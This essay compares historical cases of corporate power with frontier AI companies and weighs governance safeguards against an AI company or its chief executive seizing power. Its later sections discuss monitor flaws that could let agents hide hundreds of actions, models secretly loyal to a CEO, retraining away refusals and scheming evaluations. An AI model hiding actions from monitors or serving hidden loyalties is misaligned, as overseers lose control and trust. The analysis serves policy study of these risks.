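In 1877, before he had any power in Africa, King Leopold II of Belgium wrote privately that he did not want to miss getting "a slice of this magnificent African cake". In 1884 and 1885 the major powers recognised his claim to the Congo, which he acquired as a private person and never visited. He promised to suppress the slave trade, allow free trade and improve the lives of the inhabitants. This is a fairly clear case of power letting a man act on aims he already had.

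Leopold II's Congo Free State claimed all land it considered vacant and forced people to gather wild rubber as demand for tyres grew in the 1890s. Soldiers took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands. Estimates of the fall in population go as high as ten million, but there was no census before Leopold's rule to compare with later ones.

George Washington Williams, an American historian who had visited the Congo, publicly accused Leopold of these abuses in 1890, with little effect. The later campaign had better evidence and an organisation behind it. E. D. Morel, who worked for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, not the goods that trade would have required. The British Parliament took up the matter in 1903, the consul Roger Casement published a detailed report in 1904, and Leopold's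 own commission confirmed much of it.

Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908, 23 years after Leopold's state began. It took on the state's debts and granted Leopold 50 million francs in recognition of his sacrifices for the colony. Belgium had lent him money in 1890 in return for the right to annex the Congo ten years later, but it let that chance pass in 1901 and acted only when foreign pressure made it willing.

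### Standard Oil and the courts

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil by around 1880. He said he was bringing order to a wasteful industry, and kerosene did become much cheaper. But the company got secret railway discounts that its competitors could not match, and used them to force those competitors to sell their businesses.

Ohio sued Standard Oil in 1890 and won in 1892. The company eventually reorganised itself under a holding company in New Jersey, where the laws were more favourable. The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split the company into 34 parts. Standard Oil obeyed. Its refineries, pipelines and share certificates would have been worth much less without courts to protect them.

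By the time the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, rivals who had found oil in Texas and elsewhere had already reduced its share of refining to below 70%. Rockefeller and his fellow shareholders kept their wealth, because they received shares in all 34 of the successor companies, and Rockefeller became a good deal richer.

### Marconi and a rule about messages

Guglielmo Marconi's company had the leading network of ship and shore radio stations by 1901, when it signed an exclusive agreement with the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The company supplied ships with equipment and operators, and told the operators not to exchange messages with other companies' stations except in an emergency. A shipowner who wanted to reach most coastal stations therefore had to choose Marconi. The company argued that competitors would otherwise profit from a network they hadn't paid for.

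In 1902 the German liner *Deutschland*, carrying the Kaiser's brother, could not exchange messages with Marconi stations because it used German equipment. Germany called an international conference the following year. A convention signed in Berlin in November 1906, in force from July 1908, required shore stations and ships to accept each other's messages whatever system they used. In 1912, after the *Titanic* sank, another conference extended the duty to messages between ships.

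The rule let Marconi keep its patents, stations and customers, and banned only the practice that had turned its lead into a monopoly. Governments could enforce it because a radio network needed stations on many countries' coasts, and each country could refuse to allow any on its own coast.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service over Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion of February 2022, and it soon became essential to the Ukrainian army. Starlink now has more than 11,000 satellites. *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer from October 2026, reports soldiers as saying that nobody else offers anything comparable.

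Musk therefore had to decide military questions that telecommunications executives do not normally face. SpaceX refused to provide service in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Ukrainians criticised the refusal as an obstacle to retaking it, according to ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ's *Starlink* (2026). Musk said he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation. In 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered a cut in service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, but SpaceX disputed the report. "How am I in this war?" he asked his biographer, Walter Isaacson. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an example of power making someone's aims clearer, because Musk had to take a position on a matter he had apparently never considered.

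From June 2023 the Pentagon paid for Ukraine's Starlink service under a contract with SpaceX. Ukraine also began using Starshield, the company's military version, which relies largely on the same satellites. Early in 2026, after Russia had begun to guide drones with smuggled terminals, SpaceX agreed to stop terminals from working when they moved above a set speed and to block any that were not on a Ukrainian list. According to ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, the resulting gaps in Russian communications helped Ukraine retake 10 to 12 kilometres on the southern front. But *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) describes how a Russian agent registered over 1,000 terminals.

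On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Nobody had warned the army. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many operations. The limit also hampered the fast interceptors Ukraine uses against jet-powered Russian drones.

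Nobody has admitted to ordering it. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cited sources who blamed the American government. Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* blamed Musk. Musk said that the US government controls Starshield, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was up to SpaceX. Service returned to normal in late October, but The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says* reports that the limit was back by November 12. In early December it was still unclear who was responsible, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

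Ukraine's Starshield contract gives it little control over SpaceX, because the contract is with the US government. It expires in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). Whoever signs a contract with a supplier gains some control over that supplier. The Pentagon can negotiate with SpaceX, and quarrelled with it over prices in 2026. Ukraine has to ask both, and each can refer it to the other. Bengal's peasants had a similar problem after 1765, when the body with the duty to govern them was not the one that held the revenue.

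On October 24, Musk said, "Were Starlink to be turned off, the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately," and added that this was a fact and not a threat.

Alternatives to Starlink are coming slowly. Tiido's *Taking over America's role in orbit* reports that the European Union plans a network of 348 satellites by 2029, and that the Franco-British operator Eutelsat has 650 in orbit, about 6% of Starlink's number. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is developing satellites, and that Democrats in the US want an investigation. If the European network is on time and good enough to replace Starlink, Ukraine will by then have depended on one company for seven years.

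### How long control took

"Control" in the table means that somebody outside the company could reliably stop the practice that had made it so powerful.

| Case | Source of power | Stated aim | Later aim | Years from dominance to control | What made control possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Monopoly, army, Bengal's taxes | Trade | Tax revenue and territory | 27 (1757–1784) | Need for a loan, an expiring charter, directors in London |
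| Congo Free State | Recognised sovereignty, private army | Ending slavery, free trade | Ivory and rubber | 23 (1885–1908) | Publicity, foreign pressure, Belgium's right to annex |
| Standard Oil | Share of refining, railway discounts | Order and cheap oil | Keeping out competitors | About 31 (1880–1911) | Federal courts, helped by new rivals |
| Marconi | Network of radio stations | Communication at sea | Monopoly of ship radio | 7 (1901–1908) | Other countries' coasts and an international rule |
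| Starlink in Ukraine | Satellites that nobody else can match | Internet access | Limits on military use, for disputed reasons | None yet after more than 4 | Contracts and, later, alternatives |

In each case, years passed before anyone with authority seriously tried to gain control, and succeeding then took at least five more. Parliament took 15 years to begin with the East India Company and 12 more to gain control. The two periods were 18 and 5 years for the Congo, 2 and 5 for Marconi, and 10 and 21 for Standard Oil, counting Ohio's lawsuit as the first serious attempt.

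A government probably wouldn't have five years if an intelligence explosion gave one AI company a decisive lead within months. Governments can sometimes act much faster with powers they already have, as the American government did against Anthropic in 2026. But Parliament had to create the Board of Control, and the Marconi case needed a new treaty. Institutions and treaties like these would have to exist before a fast-growing company needed controlling.

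### The levers that remain

The East India Company's right to trade expired every twenty years or so, which gave Parliament a regular chance to bargain with the Company and make it justify its continuation. AI companies have no comparable charter. A government that wants to change how they behave must usually pass a new law or stretch an old one, and the company can carry on in the meantime. Governments could gain similar bargaining power by issuing short-term licences for the largest training runs. Automation would not end the licensing requirement, but refusing to renew a licence has no effect if the company can safely ignore the refusal.

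Credit is probably the strongest means of controlling an AI company today, at least one that still spends more than it earns. A lender or investor can attach conditions to the next payment, as Parliament did in 1773. Automation could weaken this control if AI systems earned enough to pay for their own chips and electricity. However, the East India Company's directors thought a vast new revenue would make them secure, and seven years later they needed a rescue because the power that brought in the revenue cost so much to keep. An AI company could likewise earn hundreds of billions of dollars and still have to borrow for its next data centre.

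The Company also depended on soldiers, who could refuse to obey. In 1766 some 200 of its European officers in Bengal agreed to resign together after Clive cut their allowances. He defeated them because the Indian troops stayed loyal and he could bring in officers from Madras. The soldiers' rebellion of 1857 was far larger, and the Company's rule did not survive it. An AI company's engineers have some of the same power, since they can leave or tell the public what the company is doing. Of these checks on a company, this is the one automation would remove most directly, because a company that could replace its engineers with copies of a model would no longer depend on them.

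A state's control over the territory where a company operates looks harder for automation to remove. Parliament couldn't see what was happening in Calcutta, but the East India Company's directors, shareholders and warehouses were all in London. The large American AI companies are likewise mostly within reach of the American police. A company could build data centres abroad, as Standard Oil moved to New Jersey, but it would then be in another government's territory. To escape government control altogether, it would need the kind of private army Forethought describes, which is still conjecture.

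Control of territory gives a government much more power over companies based in its own country than over foreign ones. The nawabs ruled Bengal but still lost to the East India Company, because their commanders and bankers had better offers. Ukraine could seize every Starlink terminal in the country, but this would only cut off its own army. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and defences on an American AI model is in much the same position, because it controls only the users while the company controls the service.

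Rivals helped in most of these cases. British merchants who wanted a share of the Indian trade campaigned against the East India Company's monopoly in 1813, Texan oil weakened Standard Oil, and German radio makers had a government that would take up their complaint. Ukraine has made so little progress mainly because there is no good rival. Frontier AI companies have close rivals for now, which would help because rivals offer customers an alternative and have a commercial reason to report misconduct. But if one company automates its research well before the others, it could have no close rivals and depend much less on its employees. A government that had counted on rivals and employees as independent means of control could then lose both at about the same time.

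### Why these cases may mislead

Historians write about companies that were powerful for a long time and did great harm, but seldom about companies that regulators stopped early, so the famous cases make states look slower than they are. Suppose that 100 companies gain dangerous power, and that states bring 80 of them under control after 5 years and the other 20 after 30 years. The average delay is 10 years. If people remember all 20 slow cases but only 4 of the quick ones, the average delay among the cases they remember is nearly 26 years.

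The choice of cases also makes states look more successful than they may be. Apart from Starlink, every case here was chosen as an example of control, so each ended with somebody in control. Cases where nobody gained control are harder to recognise. Some companies lost their power because the market for their product disappeared, and governments should not get credit for that.

A more serious gap is that none of these companies was stronger than its own state at home. The East India Company overpowered Bengal, Leopold ruled the Congo and Starlink can cripple Ukraine's army, but Britain, Belgium and the United States all had far more force on their own soil than the companies did. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence about what an AI company could do to a weaker or dependent country and how slowly the company's own government might respond, but poor evidence about whether that government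 could still win against a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

A company that replaced its own government would also be easy to miss, because people would remember it as a government. The Massachusetts Bay Company is a small example. Its leaders took their charter to New England in 1630, out of the king's easy reach, and turned the shareholders' meeting into the colony's legislature. An English court did not cancel the charter until 1684.

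## Whether developers can bind themselves before the power arrives

Parliament took 27 years to bring the East India Company under control, and a government facing an AI company with a decisive lead might have only months. The company could help by limiting its own power in advance, while courts, investors and employees can still hold it to those limits. But this works only if the limits are a credible commitment, meaning that others have reason to believe the company will keep them when breaking them becomes profitable.

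### Why promises weaken as power grows

Patell and Guest study how the United States could make such a promise to other countries. In their scenario, the United States may soon have AI powerful enough to threaten those countries' survival, and it wants to persuade them not to start a war to prevent this. They describe two problems, which they call power shift and type shift.

As power shifts toward someone who has made a promise, he stands to gain more by breaking it. Suppose the penalty for breaking it is 10. If he would gain 5, he keeps the promise, because breaking it would leave him 5 worse off. If he becomes so powerful that he would gain 1,000, breaking it would leave him 990 better off despite the same penalty. Power may also make the penalty harder to enforce. If the chance of enforcement is only 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to deter him.

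Type shift means that the promiser's aims may change, or that someone else may take his place. Suppose the chief executive who signs a promise has little wish to rule and would gain only 5 by breaking it. His successor, or he himself after years of success, might enjoy ruling and gain 50. A penalty of 10 would no longer be enough, so the penalty has to be set for whoever would gain most from breaking the promise among those who might later hold the power.

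A state's promise not to dominate its rivals doesn't tell them whether it is sincere. Patell and Guest show this with a simple game in which a state wants either to dominate its rivals or to leave them alone, and only the state knows which. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain from domination and m the penalty for breaking its promise. It gets V − m if it breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V. But it makes the promise whatever m is, because its rivals would attack if it refused. Rivals therefore have to judge from the size of the penalty whether the promise will be kept. However, an aggressive state might refuse to promise if it would rather fight at once than gain the power to dominate and leave it unused.

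Paying a large sum up front also does little to show that a state is peaceful. An aggressive state gains more from being left alone than a peaceful one does, so it would pay at least as much. For the same reason, a company's spending on safety is weak evidence of what its leaders would do with power over a state.

### Raising the cost, or removing the ability

One of Patell and Guest's remedies is for a government to give itself more to lose by breaking the promise. It can make the promise in public, so that voters and other countries will punish it for going back on its word. But voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries lose the ability to punish a state once it becomes much more powerful than they are.

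A more concrete option would be an escrow, in which the United States kept many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and used them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This would deter the United States only if losing the chips still mattered to it after powerful AI had made it far richer. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

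The other remedy is to remove the ability to break the promise, for example with AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries whoever asks, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest see four main difficulties with limits on AI systems:

- Developers can't yet make a model's refusals reliable.
- Outsiders would have to check that the systems they know about obey the limits, and also that no secret systems exist.
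- People could use AI to invent something dangerous that works without any AI.
- A system with limits might help to build a successor without them.

A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same limits. But developers might then be unable to correct a mistake in its goals, and somebody could use the same method to make malicious goals permanent.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation countries actually face, in which nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible or who would get it. In that situation, a promise only has to reassure rivals enough that preventive war no longer seems worth the risk.

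### From states to companies

Patell and Guest focus on the American government partly because it might buy or take over what companies build. Much of their reasoning also applies to the companies. For a company, the equivalent of a preventive war is nationalisation by its own government. A chief executive who wants to avoid that has a reason to promise restraint, whatever he intends to do later.

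Companies can make stronger promises than states because a judge can take a company's money if it breaks a contract, and no judge can reliably do this to a nuclear power. This advantage lasts only while courts can enforce their rulings, so a company would have to make its binding promises before it became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

OpenAI and Anthropic already have something like an escrow, since they depend on other companies' machines. Those companies could cut off a developer that tried to seize power, at least until it had enough hardware of its own. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in these developers and would lose a lot by cutting them off.

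### Boards, trusts and votes

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge of the company, and the nonprofit's board can dismiss the chief executive. It has used that power once, on November 17, 2023, when it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that employees revolted, investors put huge pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

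The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI was worth little without its staff, most of whom threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The directors also explained their decision badly, so a better-prepared board might have won. Automation would remove the staff's power to rescue a chief executive, but the board would have a worse problem if the company's AI systems still obeyed him after his dismissal.

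Investors also pushed OpenAI to change its structure. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt if it had not converted to a more traditional for-profit company. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement on the new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a public benefit corporation, which has to consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The corporation's board decides how much weight to give those other interests.

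The Foundation can still appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points to a special "Class N" share that would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. But Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, notes that many of the same people sit on both boards, and that many of them joined after Altman's return. The Foundation's directors would therefore have to use this strong legal right partly against themselves.

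Elon Musk asked a federal court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict. The time limit for claiming a breach of charitable trust was three years. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that an antitrust question was still open.

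The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk, who owned a competitor, was not an ideal person to enforce it, but the time limit would also be a problem for a more suitable plaintiff. A company can move away from a promise in small steps over many years, so by the time there is enough evidence to sue, it may be too late.

A public official can also try to enforce a company's promises. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that every major AI developer faces the same problem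 and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

No court has ruled on California's claims yet. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, though a court could count many more. That sum is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The court orders and forfeited profits are a much more serious threat.

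Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that only one of the company's five classes of common stock is for sale.

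This protects Anthropic from outside investors, whose pressure helped bring Altman back at OpenAI, but it protects the public from the founders only if the trustees appoint directors willing to oppose them. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' votes count the same way, the founders can block such a change but would need other shareholders' votes to make one.

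SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has instead concentrated control. Whitehead reports that Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones, which gives Musk a clear majority of the votes. With such shares, people who own just over an eleventh of a company can outvote everyone else.

### The promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this promise. Under the version in force since February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

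The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. That is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The penalty for breaking it was mostly bad publicity, and Anthropic evidently thought falling behind would be worse.

Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, February 24. Over the next three days, Anthropic put a large part of its business at risk to keep two restrictions on Claude. The company will sometimes take large risks to keep to its principles, so it would be unfair to conclude from the policy change that its promises mean nothing. But outsiders could not easily have predicted that Anthropic would keep the restrictions that week and not its earlier policy commitment.

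The remaining part of the promise applies when one company is well ahead, which is the situation that matters most for power over a state. Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had a significant lead, and it would have to stop just when continuing would be most rewarding.

### Rules inside the model

Anthropic also tries to make the model itself an obstacle. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude never to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles Ball's point about soldiers and officials, some of whom would have refused, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly.

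If the rule worked, it would be a better safeguard than a promise by the chief executive, because every copy of the model would follow it. He would have to find a way around the rule before he could use his AI workforce against the state. He might do this by splitting the plan into tasks that each look harmless, such as designing a drone, writing its control software and finding a factory.

He could also have the rule removed. In the same document, Anthropic tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if it has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by the company. Claude may refuse to take part, but it must not deceive or sabotage the people in charge of it. These limits are sensible while nobody can be sure a model's values are good, but they let whoever controls the training replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to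 a model's parameters can undo this kind of training cheaply.

Outsiders might never see the replacement. The constitution covers Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Developers also have ordinary reasons to make versions without restrictions. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol so that METR could test the model properly (METR, 2026). A secret version for the chief executive would take little extra work, though some engineers would probably know about it as long as the company still needed engineers.

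### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This would be a considerable change. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it.

OpenAI held a trial with such evaluators that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. OpenAI escorted them and gave them devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it.

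OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information.

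Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has chosen Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine.

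Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in October over how they had handled sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16:

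| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second study not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
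| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the firms "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that credible people are doing this work but says their access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

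Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial in one respect. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

The larger problem in guarding against a company seizing power is what the evaluators are looking for. Apollo will study whether a model could work against its developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what one of its developers intended. The same tests might still reveal that loyalty, especially if they examine training data or the model's inner workings, but nobody has asked the evaluators to investigate the chief executive.

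Their methods are also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test setting. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often wrong or overconfident. An evaluator looking for a secret loyalty would have little reason to trust the company's own model to analyze the evidence.

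### Rules that somebody else enforces

Cotra would rely on two requirements instead of promises. The first is that companies sell any model they use internally. This would prevent exclusive access, but it would have forced Anthropic to choose between selling Mythos to criminals and not using it at all, even to repair software. Companies could sell dangerous models only to approved buyers, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve. Selling a model also wouldn't give buyers the hardware needed to run many copies of it.

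Cotra's second requirement is that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. This addresses a weakness of Claude's constitution, which is that Anthropic can change it by itself. The requirement would do less against a president who works with the company and has enough support to change the law.

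Forethought recommends several safeguards at once. Developers should:

- write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and government contracts, and have independent groups try to break them
- search models, training data and code for secret loyalties
- protect their systems against their own senior executives as well as outsiders
- tell others what their models can do and how they use their computing power
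- share their best AI with several independent parties

Governments should make these measures compulsory and build enough expertise in both the executive and the legislature to supervise them. They should also buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Several weak safeguards can be strong together if they fail independently. Five safeguards that each have a 50% chance of stopping a power grab would together have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵). But if one chief executive can switch off all five, they are hardly better than one, so it matters a great deal who could undo each safeguard. The speeds in the table are rough judgments.

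| Device | Who could undo it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's control of the board | Its own directors, by not using it; staff and investors, by revolting | At once, or within days as in 2023 | Few people if the directors stay silent; everyone if there is a revolt |
| Anthropic's trust | A supermajority of shareholders, if the 2023 rule still applies | Weeks | Investors and regulators |
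| A published safety policy | The company's leaders | A day | Anyone who reads the new version, but not if the company quietly ignores the old one |
| A model's rule against seizing power | Whoever controls its training or has its parameters | Days or less | A few engineers, or nobody if AI does their work |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by limiting access or not renewing the contract | Weeks to months | The evaluators, who may not be free to give details |
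| Cotra's two requirements, as law | Legislators by repeal, or officials by not enforcing them | Months for repeal, at once for non-enforcement | The outside party that checks compliance, if it still has access |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Defence officials | Months to years | Legislators and the suppliers who lose contracts |

A company can most quickly undo the safeguards that it alone controls, and one of these, the rule inside the model, is also the hardest to monitor. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove government oversight by himself and might never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity arose.

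Forethought also argues that even powerful people should want these limits while they don't know who will come out ahead. Suppose five company heads have equal chances of gaining sole control, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. Each can expect 20 without limits but would get 50 for certain with binding ones, so all five should support the limits. If one came to believe he had a 60% chance of winning, he would expect 60 without limits and would have a reason to oppose them.
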